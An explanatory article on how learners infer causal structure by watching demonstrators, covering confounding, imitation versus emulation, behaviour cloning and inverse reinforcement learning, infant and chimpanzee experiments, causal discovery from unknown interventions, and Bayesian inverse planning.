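# Learning causal structure by watching other agents: demonstrations, inferred goals and machine learning methods

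## What watching another agent can and cannot show about causes

In learning causes by observation, a learner finds out what causes what by watching another agent, the demonstrator, act. Children do this when they watch an adult work a latch, and engineers try to get robots and other machine learning systems to do it from recorded demonstrations. Research on the subject comes from developmental psychology, the statistics of cause and effect, and imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from examples of someone performing it.

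In *Cause and Intent*, Goodman, Baker and Tenenbaum (2009) gave adults a short story that illustrates most of the difficulty of inferring causes from another person's actions. A coworker at a plant nursery pours a yellow liquid and a blue liquid at the same moment on some almost-dead flowers of a kind the reader has not seen before. By the end of the day, the flowers are growing again. The yellow liquid alone may have revived them, or the blue alone. Perhaps either would have been enough, or only the two together, or the flowers would have recovered anyway. Because the coworker poured both liquids at once, the events alone give little evidence for telling these possibilities apart.

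The learner here doesn't know the causal structure (which liquids, if any, affect the flowers), what the coworker wanted, or what the coworker knew about the liquids. A person saving the flowers and a person emptying two old bottles might make the same movements. What the learner can infer about each unknown depends on the other two. If the coworker wanted the flowers to live and knew exactly what the liquids do, pouring two when one would suffice would be wasted effort, so the double pour is evidence that the flowers need both. The adults who read the story bet more, on average, on "both together" than on any other answer. But a coworker who had no idea which bottle mattered might well pour both too, and then the learner couldn't rule out any of the possibilities. Goodman and colleagues use the term "knowledgeable-agent assumption" for the assumption that the demonstrator's beliefs about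 the causal structure are true.

### Causal graphs, interventions and confounders

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to every variable it directly affects, and the arrows never form a loop. In the nursery, it is not yet known whether arrows run from "yellow" and "blue" to "recovery". Each variable also has a mechanism, a function that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it and from background factors left out of the graph.

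An intervention, written do(x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. On the graph, do(x) erases every arrow that points into X and leaves all the other mechanisms unchanged. P(y | x) is the probability of y among the occasions when x happened, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when somebody makes x happen. The two can differ when X and Y have a common cause, called a confounder.

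Take an attendant who stands by a lift and presses a button only when she hears the lift coming. In any given minute the lift comes with probability one half, and the door opens exactly when it arrives. The button does nothing. The graph has one arrow from the lift's approach to the press, by way of the attendant's ears, and another from the approach to the door. Someone who watches for a hundred minutes sees about fifty presses and about fifty openings, always together, so P(open | press) = 1 and P(open | no press) = 0. No correlation could be stronger. Now let the learner press the button at moments that have nothing to do with the lift:

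P(open | do(press)) = P(lift) × 1 + P(no lift) × 0 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Keeping everyone's hands off the button also gives 0.5, so the effect of the button is zero.

Watching for longer would not have helped. If a second building had a button that really did open the door, whether or not the lift was there, and an attendant with the same habit, the two buildings would produce the same record, minute by minute.

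| Probability that the door opens | Button does nothing | Button opens the door |
|---|---|---|
| when the attendant presses | 1 | 1 |
| when the attendant does not press | 0 | 0 |
| when the learner presses at random moments | 0.5 | 1 |
| when the learner prevents all pressing | 0.5 | 0 |

Watching fills in the upper two rows, but the buildings differ only in the lower two. Lange and Kording (2025) make the general point with a regression in *Causality in the human niche*. Let y = βx + δz + noise, where z is a confounder that the learner does not observe. The slope that the learner estimates from x and y alone is on average β plus δ times the slope of z on x, and a larger sample does not remove the second term. For the lift, β is 0, δ is 1, and the approach and the press coincide, so the estimate is 1 and the learner wrongly attributes everything the lift does to the button. According to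 Lange and Kording, avoiding this error requires either prior knowledge about which structures are plausible or a different kind of data. Such data is often easy to get in daily life. A lamp that goes on whenever a switch moves might be on a timer, or somebody might be controlling both, but a person who flips the switch at an arbitrary moment and sees the lamp respond can set aside most such explanations.

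Confounding can also make the worse of two actions look better. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) describe a clinic with two treatments, where patients' ages are rescaled to run evenly from 0 to 1. Every patient younger than 0.4 recovers on the first treatment, but only those younger than 0.4 − Δ recover on the second, where Δ is between 0 and 0.4. The first treatment is therefore better, but the physician gives it only to patients aged 0.8 and over, who recover on neither, and gives everyone else the second. If Δ is 0.2, a learner who watches the clinic without seeing the ages finds that nobody recovers on the first treatment and a quarter recover on the second (those below 0.2, out of everyone below 0.8). If the learner assigned treatments regardless of age, 40 per cent would recover on the first and 20 per cent on the second.

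This physician is a poor model to learn from, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn that a demonstrator may allocate treatments badly or have other goals. But the attendant behaves sensibly and still misleads the learner. In both cases the demonstrator acted on something that the learner did not see and that also affected the outcome. The same could happen in the nursery if the coworker tends the flowers only on days when the greenhouse is warm. This is awkward for the learner, because the coworker's reasons were also what made the double pour informative.

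Writers disagree on how to classify an observed action. Bareinboim and colleagues treat watching other agents as passive observation, or "seeing" rather than "doing". The developmental psychologist Andrew Meltzoff argues in *Infants' Causal Learning* (2007) that an intervention can be one's own or another person's, and that people learn from both. He borrows a three-level scale from the philosopher James Woodward. At the lowest level, a creature understands only what its own actions bring about. At the middle level, it understands that the same relations hold when others act, and at the highest, that they also hold in nature when nobody acts. A learner must reach at least the middle level to get causal knowledge from a demonstration. The two positions are probably compatible. The coworker's pour is an intervention on the flowers, but it also has causes of its own, some of which the learner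 cannot see.

### Copying the movement or reproducing the result

In *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, Lopes, Melo and colleagues identify three things that an observer can take from a demonstration: the movements, the outcome, and the intention, which the observer has to infer from the demonstrator's choice among possible actions. Imitation is copying the movements, and emulation is reproducing the outcome by any means. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* calls these process-oriented and goal-oriented learning. Usage varies a little, and Lopes and colleagues reserve "imitation" for copying what the observer takes to be intentional, so someone imitating a spoken sentence would leave out the speaker's cough.

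Their smallest example has two states, X and Y, and two actions, A and B, either of which leads from X to Y. The demonstrator does A. An emulator cares only about reaching Y, so it gives both actions a score of 1. If A worked only nine times in ten, the emulator would switch to B, even though nobody had demonstrated it. An imitator scores A at 1 and B at 0, because the demonstrator could have done B but chose A. In the full model, the observer also has its own preferences, mostly for saving energy, and acts on a weighted sum of the scores from preference, emulation and imitation.

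Emulation requires more causal knowledge than imitation. A person who pours both liquids as the coworker did can revive the flowers without knowing which liquid matters, and will notice this gap only when the yellow bottle is empty. An imitator who takes over the attendant's job and copies her habits will see the door open after every press of the button, and may never discover that the button does nothing. Successful copying is therefore weak evidence that the learner understands anything about causes.

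It is also hard to tell from behaviour whether a learner is copying the action or aiming for the result, since, as Meltzoff points out, anyone who copies the action accurately also produces the result. To separate the two, Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds a failed attempt, in which an adult tried to pull apart a dumbbell-shaped toy but their hands slid off the ends. Faithful copying would have reproduced the slip, but the infants pulled the toy apart significantly more often than infants who had seen no attempt. With an oversized version, they used grips of their own, such as pushing outward against the inner faces of the two ends.

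### Policies, rewards and two ways of learning from a demonstrator

Machine learning describes a similar contrast with the terms "policy" and "reward". A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s). The attendant's policy is to press with probability 1 when she hears the lift and with probability 0 otherwise. A reward is a number that scores an action in a situation, and an agent that pursues a reward tries to maximize the expected total over time.

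Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning on pairs of situations and actions to train a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action a from the observed situation s. For policies that output probabilities, training minimises −log π(a | s) over the demonstrated pairs, which raises the probability of the demonstrator's actions (*Physical AI*, 2026, a survey of learning for robots). Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that an agent pursues from its behaviour, and a learner can then look for a policy that does well by that reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the difference as learning how a demonstrator solves a task versus learning why the demonstrator behaves that way.

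*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning with a robot that must cross a city quickly and learns from a human driver's routes. With behaviour cloning, the robot learns to turn right at a particular junction. With inverse reinforcement learning, it might learn that the driver prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which it can apply on streets where the driver never went.

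Cloning thus roughly corresponds to imitation, and inverse reinforcement learning to emulation, although a reward can also depend on how something is done. In their basic forms, neither method produces a causal graph. A cloned policy is a model of what the demonstrator does, and its training doesn't use the consequences of those actions. Inverse reinforcement learning needs some model of the effects of actions to work out which policy a given reward favours, but it usually gets that model from a simulator or separate trials.

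### Why demonstrations are attractive anyway

The learner can instead experiment for itself, which is sometimes the better choice. Gammelli and colleagues write that when trials are easy to run, for instance because a good simulator exists, reinforcement learning may be more effective than imitation. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error against a given reward.

Trials are often slow, expensive or dangerous. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that reinforcement learning can take thousands or millions of steps, and that training from demonstrations is typically much faster. A robot that works close to people cannot safely try out bad actions on them, and ethics limit how far a physician can experiment to learn what several drugs do in combination. Some skills are also hard to specify except by demonstration. *Physical AI* gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet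 cup.

Watching can also give a learner a solution that it would seldom find alone. Meltzoff placed a rubber giraffe out of reach of 120 infants aged 16 to 22 months, put a 17-inch rake in front of them and gave them one minute. Of the 80 who had not seen how to use the rake, 6 got the giraffe (7.5 per cent). Half of those 80 had watched an adult touch the giraffe with the rake without pulling it in, so a lack of interest in the tool does not explain their failure. Of the 40 who had watched an adult fetch the toy, 20 succeeded. The gain depended heavily on age. After watching, 70 per cent of the 20- and 22-month-olds succeeded, against 30 per cent of the younger infants, who tended to grab the rake confidently but then get stuck, because the head of the rake has to be behind the toy before pulling works. Meltzoff suspects that infants benefit from a demonstration when they are already close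 to solving the problem themselves. If so, a demonstration helps a learner that already has some of the causal knowledge more than one that has none.

### What the learner has to decide

A learner that wants causal knowledge from a demonstration first has to judge whether it can treat the observed action like an experiment it ran itself, or whether the action was a response to a hidden cause of the outcome, as the attendant's press was. It also has to infer the demonstrator's goal, and it does best to infer the goal and the causal structure together, because they jointly explain the action. Then it must decide which steps to copy and how far to trust that the demonstrator knew what each step was for.

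If the learner wants to pursue the demonstrator's goals in a different way, it needs to infer the demonstrator's reward and also its beliefs, some of which may have been false. If the learner clones a policy instead, it has to choose the policy's inputs carefully, because the policy can come to rely on something correlated with the demonstrator's action rather than on what caused it, an error called causal confusion. If the demonstrator saw more than the learner did, the learner must establish whether the variables it observes are enough to correct for the difference.

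A learner that watches video must also infer the actions, because the recording shows changes in the world but not what was done to cause them. A language model, which learns to predict text, works from written records of what people did and why, and its builders have to ask how much causal structure those records contain. Someone also has to test what the learner has inferred, for instance by checking what it predicts when a person presses the button for no reason.

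## When an observed action can be treated as an experiment

An observer who sees someone flip a switch and a light come on doesn't know why the person flipped it at that moment, and has to decide whether to reason as if the observer had flipped it. Toddlers seem to reason this way almost automatically. This works well unless the demonstrator was responding to something that also affected the outcome.

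### Learning from oneself, from other agents and from nature

Meltzoff borrowed this scale from Woodward's (2007) *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*. Woodward calls a creature's viewpoint egocentric if the creature learns only from its own actions, agent causal if it also learns from other agents' actions, and fully causal if it learns even from events that no agent started.

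Woodward illustrates what the fully causal viewpoint requires with a thought experiment by the primatologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call. An ape sees the wind shake a branch so that fruit falls, something it has never seen before. To make use of this, the ape has to treat the shaking as a separate step that a hand or a pulled vine could produce as well as the wind. Tomasello and Call expected that most primatologists would be astounded if the ape then shook the branch itself. Nobody had run the experiment when Woodward wrote.

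A learner has a statistical reason to treat a person's action differently from a gust of wind. A storm might move a branch and separately loosen its fruit, whereas a person who shakes a branch has usually chosen the moment for reasons unrelated to how loose the fruit is. The exceptions matter a good deal, but it is still reasonable for a learner to favour agents as sources of causal evidence.

### Toddlers who predict an event but do not try to cause it

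Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues (2010), in *Just do it?*, ran an experiment with children that was similar to the ape experiment. On a large stage, a block slid along a track, apparently by itself, until it touched a base. A visible wire ran from the base to a toy plane, which lit up and spun as soon as the block arrived. After four runs, the block touched the base but the plane stayed off. Sixteen of 18 toddlers (mean age 24 months) and 16 of 18 preschoolers (mean age 47 months) looked towards the plane in anticipation, so both groups had learned that the block touching the base predicted the plane turning on.

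The experimenter then handed over the block and asked the child to make the toy go. Ten of the 16 preschoolers who had passed the first test pushed the block to the base unprompted within a minute. None of the 16 toddlers did. When the experimenter showed them most of the movement, 14 completed it, but none looked up to see whether the plane would start. Bonawitz and colleagues counted a child as successful only if the child moved the block and looked to the plane. They then varied what other toddlers saw or heard.

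| What the toddlers saw or heard | Successful toddlers |
|---|---|
| The block slides by itself | 0 of 14 |
| The same, without the run in which the plane fails | 1 of 14 |
| An adult's hand appears to push the block | 13 of 16 |
| The block slides by itself, and a hand appears only on the last run, when the plane fails | 9 of 16 |
| The block slides by itself, with the plane plugged straight into the base | 11 of 16 |
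| The block slides by itself while an adult says "the block can make it go" | 18 of 32 |
| The block slides by itself while an adult says "See the block? Here it goes!" | 1 of 16 |

These comparisons rule out several less interesting explanations. The toddlers who failed had noticed the sequence, could move the block and wanted the plane to spin, since all of them made it spin repeatedly once someone had shown them how. Nor were they too frightened or confused by a self-moving block to act, because toddlers coped with one in the fourth and fifth rows. Contact alone doesn't explain the pattern either. Plugging the plane into the base helped, but toddlers also succeeded with the wire back in place when a hand was on the block. Bonawitz and colleagues warn, however, that they ran the experiments separately and did not randomly assign children across them.

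The fourth row is the most surprising. Those toddlers saw a person push the block only once, and the plane did not start, yet more than half then expected their own push to start it. Perhaps seeing the hand push the block led them to attribute a goal to the adult, and that goal led them to connect the block with the plane.

A hand might also attract attention or make a movement easier to copy. Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012), in *Mind the Gap*, tested both possibilities by showing no hand and asking for no action. Some toddlers saw the block start moving from rest. Others saw it come out from behind a barrier already moving, as if somebody had pushed it. The block then slid behind a screen, the plane did or did not start, and the experimenters removed the screen to show whether the block was touching the base. Only the second group looked longer when the outcome seemed impossible,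 with the plane running without contact or staying off despite contact. When the experimenters removed the barrier and revealed a hand, toddlers who had seen the block start by itself stared for 17.6 seconds on average, against 10.0 seconds for those who had seen it arrive in motion. The second group had apparently assumed a hand all along, and this unseen agent was enough to make them expect the block to work by contact.

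Toddlers look for a missing cause when an event has no visible agent, and they readily accept a person's action as a candidate without any evidence. In *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events*, a light came on with no visible explanation, and an experimenter later pressed a button that the toddlers had never seen paired with it. Eleven of 16 looked from the button to the light, compared with only 4 of 16 when an earlier action by the experimenter had already explained the light. Young children also do not always fail to act on what they observe. Taylor, Cheke and colleagues report that 24-month-olds can produce an effective new action after observing a cause and its effect, and Bonawitz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 14-month-olds pushed a cloth to move a toy after seeing the cloth move by itself. The cloth touched the toy, which is consistent with the result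 for the plugged-in plane.

### What toddlers and chimpanzees take from another's action

Children learn early from watching a person act. In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) showed three-month-olds a person reaching over a barrier to touch a ball, which lit up. After the barrier was removed, the infants looked longer at a reach that still took the detour than at a direct one (15.4 against 12.4 seconds). This difference disappeared when there was a small gap between the hand and the ball and a half-second delay before the ball lit up. Infants at that age seem to expect people to affect only what they touch.

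This limit is weaker by 14 months. Meltzoff had an adult bend down and touch a box with his forehead, which lit the box. When infants later got the box, 67 per cent of those who had seen this touched it with their own foreheads, and none of the others did. In a later version, the touch lit a second box two feet away, and infants who copied it turned at once to watch the second box.

An infant who copies an unusual act and waits for its result may still be unable to choose between two possible causes. Meltzoff, Waismeyer and Gopnik (2012) addressed this in *Learning about causes from people*. According to *Causal learning from probabilistic events in 24-month-olds* (Waismeyer, Meltzoff and Gopnik, 2015), an adult performed the same action on two objects, and only one produced a distant effect. The 24-month-olds then acted on the effective object and, before the effect happened, looked towards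 the place where it would occur. Since the adult had made the same movement with both objects, the children could not have learned which one to use by imitating the movement.

In the 2015 study, the actions that toddlers watched didn't always work. An adult put one of two objects on a box, and a machine 30 centimetres away sometimes released a marble. One object worked four times out of six, the other two out of six. Of 32 toddlers, 23 chose the better object first. In a second experiment, the better object again worked four times out of six and the other worked four times out of twelve, so both produced four marbles. Twenty-two of 32 toddlers chose the better object, which means they weren't just counting successes.

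The gap rules out contact as an explanation, the matched movements rule out imitation, and the absence of causal wording rules out instruction. Differences in attention are also ruled out, or nearly so, because the toddlers watched about 98 per cent of the first display and 95 per cent of the second, and the adult made no more eye contact when using one object than the other. Waismeyer and colleagues point out that the toddlers could have been avoiding the object that had failed more often. The toddlers had also used two other objects on the same box beforehand, so they knew that putting things on it could bring marbles. A person acted in every condition, so the study alone can't show that the person mattered.

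Temporal order is another cue. In *One- and Two-Year-Olds Grasp That Causes Must Precede Their Effects* (2023), an adult performed one action on a puzzle box, a sticker came out, and the adult performed a second action. The 41 toddlers who saw this mostly tried the first action. Another 42 did the same even when the first action was farther from the sticker dispenser than the second and disconnected from it.

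Tennie, Völter and colleagues (2019), in *Chimpanzees use observed temporal directionality to learn novel causal relations*, adapted an experiment from the 2012 toddler study for chimpanzees. A person pressed one button just as juice began to flow and another two seconds later. Each press lasted two seconds and overlapped completely with the juice, so association alone favoured neither button. Of 17 chimpanzees, 13 chose the first button on the first trial and 14 on the second, which used new buttons. In the next session the sides were reversed and the preference vanished, with 6 and 7 of 17 choosing correctly. Pressing either button had produced juice in the tests, and most of the animals that had settled on one side kept choosing it.

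This is decent evidence that chimpanzees can learn from another's action, at least when they first meet a problem. Researchers seem to disagree about where chimpanzees belong on Woodward's scale. Woodward took Tomasello and Call to place them near the egocentric end, whereas Gärdenfors and Lombard (2018), in *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies*, use a young chimpanzee watching her mother crack a nut as their example of agent causal learning. The juice experiment supports the second view, though the simpler rule of pressing whatever moved when the juice started would also produce the result.

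### The condition a demonstration has to meet

In the juice and toy-plane experiments, the learners who chose "correctly" had inferred a causal relation that did not exist. Every button in the juice experiment was a dummy, and the experimenter released the juice with a hidden foot pedal, pressed in time with a metronome. In the toy-plane experiment, an assistant behind the stage switched on the plane. The experimenters' plan was a confounder because it caused both the visible action and the effect. Such experiments can measure how readily a learner treats an action as an intervention, but not how often that is justified.

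According to Woodward, an observed action counts as an intervention on X for learning about Y only if it changes X in such a way that Y can change only through X. Neither the action nor anything that caused it may affect Y by another route. Someone who changes a barometer's reading by changing the air pressure breaks the first condition, and will wrongly conclude that the reading causes storms. Woodward illustrates the second with a doctor in a badly run drug trial who unknowingly gives the drug to the healthier patients. The doctor acts voluntarily, but the patients' health influences both who gets the drug and who recovers.

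Woodward suggests that people assume by default that their own voluntary actions meet the condition, and that they are right often enough for the assumption to be useful. The assumption is occasionally wrong. Woodward once put a key in a car door just before a neighbouring car's alarm went off, and had a strong impression of having caused it. Bonawitz and colleagues defend the same default for other people's actions, arguing that if an event consistently follows an intentional action, the action is more likely to be the cause than something else that happened to occur at the same times.

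That argument deals with coincidence, but purposeful action creates a different problem. Let s be everything that influenced the demonstrator's choice, and π(a | s) the demonstrator's policy. Among the occasions on which the demonstrator does a, the situation s occurs with probability P(s | a) = π(a | s)P(s)/P(a). The onlooker therefore sees

P(y | a) = Σ P(y | a, s) P(s | a)

while trials at arbitrary moments would give

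P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, s) P(s)

where both sums run over all situations s. The two agree if the demonstrator acts with the same probability in every situation, or if the features that guide the action make no difference to the outcome. Skilled demonstrators tend to violate both conditions, because much of their skill lies in responding to the features that do make a difference. A gardener who waters only drooping plants can make water look like poison. In this one respect, a child banging at random on a control panel is a better experimenter than the engineer who runs the plant.

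Temporal order won't reveal the problem, since the attendant's press also comes before the door opens. Asking what the demonstrator could have perceived beforehand helps more. Demonstrations designed to reveal a structure are also safer. Woodward describes children who learned how two interlocking gears and a switch were connected by watching what happened when someone turned the switch off, removed one gear and turned the switch on again. Those actions followed a plan for isolating causes and were not responses to the gears.

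### Causal discovery when nobody recorded the target

A similar decision arises in causal discovery, where a program infers a causal graph from data, when the data come from several periods and somebody is known to have interfered in one of them, but the variables they changed are unknown. An onlooker is often in this position, for example when they see a hand move over a control panel but don't know which variable it has set.

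Suppose a heater is on for half of all mornings, and the room is warm on 80 per cent of mornings when the heater is on and 20 per cent when it is off. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the heater warms the room or warmth switches on the heater. Then somebody starts operating the heater, and it is on for 90 per cent of mornings.

| Probability | Ordinary mornings | Somebody operates the heater | A visitor has taken off a pullover |
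|---|---|---|---|
| heater on | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| warm, if heater on | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| warm, if heater off | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| warm | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| heater on, if warm | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| heater on, if cold | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

If the arrow runs from heater to warmth, the top three rows describe the two mechanisms, and the interference changed only the one that sets the heater. If the arrow runs from warmth to heater, the bottom three rows describe the mechanisms, and both changed. A learner that assumes each interference disturbs as few mechanisms as possible picks the first graph and infers that the interference was with the heater.

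*Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions* (Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea. The method trains a small neural network to predict each variable from its possible causes, and keeps a separate probability for each possible arrow. It first fits the networks to data collected without interventions. When data from an unknown intervention arrive, it treats the variable whose predictions have worsened most as the likely target. It then leaves that variable out of the score and raises the probabilities of the arrows that best predict the others. The method assumes that each intervention targets a single variable and that there are no hidden confounders.

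Later work relaxed these assumptions. In *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020) learn the graph and the targets together, allow an intervention to have several targets, and penalise unnecessary arrows and targets. They prove that, under their assumptions and with unlimited data, the best-scoring solution has the right targets and a graph that differs from the true one only in ways those interventions cannot reveal. Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues (2020) extended the theory to variables with hidden confounders.

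An unknown target is thus manageable, but an intervener who reacts to the system is harder to handle. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, by Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2020), adds the intervener's choices to the graph as extra variables and states the common assumptions that nothing in the system affects these choices and that they share no hidden cause with it.

The last column of the table shows what can happen otherwise. A visitor takes off a pullover on 90 per cent of warm mornings and 10 per cent of cold ones. Taking it off affects neither the heater nor the room. A learner that treats the pullover mornings as an intervention with an unknown target finds that the bottom rows now need only one change and the top rows need two. It concludes that removing a pullover warms the room and that a warm room switches on the heater. If the visitor had responded to the hum of the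 heater instead, the figures would match the middle column exactly. The learner would then correctly infer that the heater warms the room, but would also believe that taking off a pullover turns on the heater.

More mornings of the same kind would only make the learner more confident in its mistake. If the visitor tossed a coin each morning to decide about the pullover, all six figures would return to their ordinary values and reveal the mistake. Asking the visitor for a reason might also be enough, since the answer "I was getting hot" would tell the learner which causal arrow it had left out.

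## Inferring the demonstrator's goal and the causal structure together

A learner often can't ask a demonstrator for a reason, and an infant can't ask at all, but the learner can instead infer the reason from the action. In a case like the double pour at the nursery, the learner doesn't know what the liquids do either, and has to work out both the reason and the liquids' effects from the same few movements.

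### Failed attempts

Failed attempts are a good test of whether infants infer goals, because the infant never sees the intended result. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds, in groups of ten, with five toys, including the dumbbell that an adult tried and failed to pull apart. Some infants watched the adult succeed with each toy. Others watched the adult fail three times, for instance by letting a string of beads fall just outside a cylinder. Infants completed the intended action in 80 per cent of trials after failed attempts and 76 per cent after successful ones, compared with 20 per cent after the adult had handled the toys without any apparent aim and 24 per cent when there was no demonstration.

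To test whether the movements alone suggested what to do, Meltzoff built a device with pincers that pulled at the dumbbell and slipped off, much as the adult's hands had done. Of the 30 infants who watched a person fail, 60 per cent pulled the toy apart, compared with 10 per cent of the 30 who watched the device fail, although both groups watched almost without looking away. Infants probably do attribute goals to some machines, however. According to the review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants and toddlers*, some studies have found that infants as young as six and a half months can identify the goals of a humanoid robot.

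Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, proposed a simpler explanation, that an infant might notice that the toy's parts fit together without thinking about the adult. In a failed attempt, the adult brings the right parts together. The beads touch the rim of the cylinder before they fall, whereas in the aimless handling they never come near it. Huang and colleagues showed 17-month-olds the parts held about a centimetre apart for ten seconds, with no attempt to join them. These infants completed 48 per cent of the acts, compared with 44 per cent for infants who saw failed attempts and 70 per cent for infants who saw successes. In another experiment, 19-month-olds who saw only how each toy looked before and after the act did about as well (48 per cent) as those who saw failed attempts (54 per cent).

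Huang and colleagues also recorded each infant's first action. It was the intended act about 60 per cent of the time after a successful demonstration, but only 24 to 32 per cent of the time after a failed attempt. Many infants who saw a failed attempt therefore seem to have explored the toy before finding the intended act, which fits poorly with Meltzoff's impression that they went straight to it.

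The simpler explanation has gaps too. An adult who holds beads over a cylinder for ten seconds looks much like someone about to drop them in, so that display may have suggested a goal. The explanation also doesn't account for the result with the pincers, which moved the dumbbell the same way the hands did. Each group in Huang and colleagues' experiments had only ten infants, which is too few to show that two displays work equally well. Huang and colleagues report that Bellagamba and Tomasello replicated Meltzoff's result with 18-month-olds, but found that 12-month-olds seldom completed the intended act. Infants probably begin to use the adult's goal at some point in the second year, and the objects probably make this a good deal easier.

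### The lamp and the forehead

A goal may also explain why someone chose one means over another. The infants who lit Meltzoff's box with their foreheads could have used their hands more easily. In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király suggested that infants copy the odd movement because the adult's hands were free. On this account, infants infer that the adult must have had a reason not to use her hands, so using the head might matter. To test this, they had the adult pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around her body with both hands while she lit a lamp with her forehead. The blanket gave her an obvious reason to use her head that did not apply to the infants, and far fewer 14-month-olds copied her.

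This became known as "rational imitation". Two of the original researchers repeated the experiment in *Beyond rational imitation*, by Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013). Other attempts to repeat it include Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, and Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*.

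| Infants who used their heads | Adult's hands free | Adult's hands under the blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 2002 | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues | 71% | 29% |
| Király and colleagues, adult addresses the infant | 65% | 24% |
| Heimann and colleagues | 46% | 46% |

The difference has appeared several times, but not always, and researchers disagree about its cause. Beisert and colleagues think the blanket distracts infants from the head movement. They had an adult wear the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up so that infants could get used to it. The adult's hands were just as occupied as before, and the infants had longer to notice this, but 11 of 15 copied the head touch. If infants were reasoning about the adult's constraints, few should have copied it.

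Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues proposed that motor ease explains the copying. Infants who lean forward to touch a lamp with their heads put their hands on the table for balance, so they may find the action easier to copy from an adult in the same posture. As Heimann and colleagues describe it, infants often copied the head touch when the adult rested her hands on two balls on the table, and copied it less when she held them in the air or had them free beneath a blanket fastened with a large button. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, object that infants may not understand buttons and may have assumed that the hidden hands were holding the blanket. The result with the familiar blanket is also a problem for the motor explanation, because most infants copied the adult even though her posture did not match theirs.

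Heimann and colleagues found no difference in a study of 63 children. However, the adult in the study did not shiver or say she was cold, so the children may not have understood why her hands were under the blanket.

Király and colleagues have themselves given up part of the original explanation. They point out that it was almost impossible to refute, because it took infants to be reasoning rationally both when they copied an adult whose hands were free and when they didn't copy one whose hands were occupied. They now think that when an adult makes eye contact with infants or speaks to them, the infants assume they are being shown something worth knowing, and so copy even an odd action. In their experiment, infants copied the head touch only after that kind of demonstration. Studies of failed attempts are therefore better evidence than the lamp study that infants read goals.

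Knowing the goal seems to help infants learn how something works. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* describes an experiment with 70 infants aged 16 months, in which an adult used a rake to fetch a toy car. For some infants, the adult first stretched an arm towards the car and said, "I can't get it". The editorial *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions* reports that infants were more likely to learn to use the tool when the adult had shown this intention first. The adult's use of the rake did not depend on this added step, but infants who saw the step knew what the rake was for before they saw it move.

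### Inverse planning

An agent plans by using its goals and beliefs to choose actions. Inverse planning, a term that Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe used in 2007, means inferring those goals and beliefs from the actions. The learner estimates how likely the observed action would have been under each possible combination of goal and belief, then uses Bayes' rule to multiply that likelihood by how plausible the combination was beforehand.

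To do this, the learner needs a rule for how people choose. A common one is called softmax:

P(a | goal, beliefs) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(a′))

V(a) is the value the person expects from action a, meaning the expected reward minus the cost. The sum runs over all available actions. The parameter β describes how reliably the person picks the best action. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the action with the highest value.

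The rule can express the original reasoning about the lamp. Suppose that lighting it adds 6 to the adult's utility, touching it with a hand subtracts 1, touching it with the forehead subtracts 3, and β is 1. If any touch works, she expects 5 from using a hand, 3 from using her head and 0 from doing nothing. She uses her head with probability e³/(e⁵ + e³ + 1), or 12 per cent. If only the forehead works, she expects −1 from using a hand, and the probability that she uses her head rises to 94 per cent. Seeing the head touch therefore multiplies the odds that the head is necessary by about eight. When her hands are full, she can only use her head or do nothing. She uses her head 95 per cent of the time whichever way the lamp works, so the head touch is no evidence about the lamp.

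An infant who was 90 per cent sure that any touch would light the lamp should be only 53 per cent sure after seeing an adult with free hands use her head. That would be a good reason to try both hands and head. All the infants in the 2002 experiment touched the lamp with their hands, usually before trying anything else, and it lit up. This should have shown them that hands were enough, but most infants in the hands-free group used their heads anyway. Inference about how the lamp works can't explain why they did, so communication or simple interest in the odd movement probably plays some part.

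### One formula for causes and goals

Goodman and colleagues combine inverse planning with a causal graph. Let S be the causal structure, U the demonstrator's utility function (which outcomes the demonstrator wants and how strongly they prefer to avoid each action), A the observed action and E the events that follow. The learner sees A and E and tries to infer S and U.

The formula follows from three assumptions. The demonstrator's wishes have no bearing on how the world works, so the learner's prior for the pair is P(S)P(U). The demonstrator chooses an action in view of those wishes and of beliefs about the causal structure. Under the knowledgeable-agent assumption, these beliefs are simply S, which makes the probability of the action P(A | S, U). Finally, what happens next depends on the action and the structure but not on why the demonstrator acted, which gives P(E | A, S). Multiplying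 these terms gives the probability of the whole story, and Bayes' rule turns it into the learner's conclusion:

P(S, U | A, E) ∝ P(E | A, S) × P(A | S, U) × P(S) × P(U)

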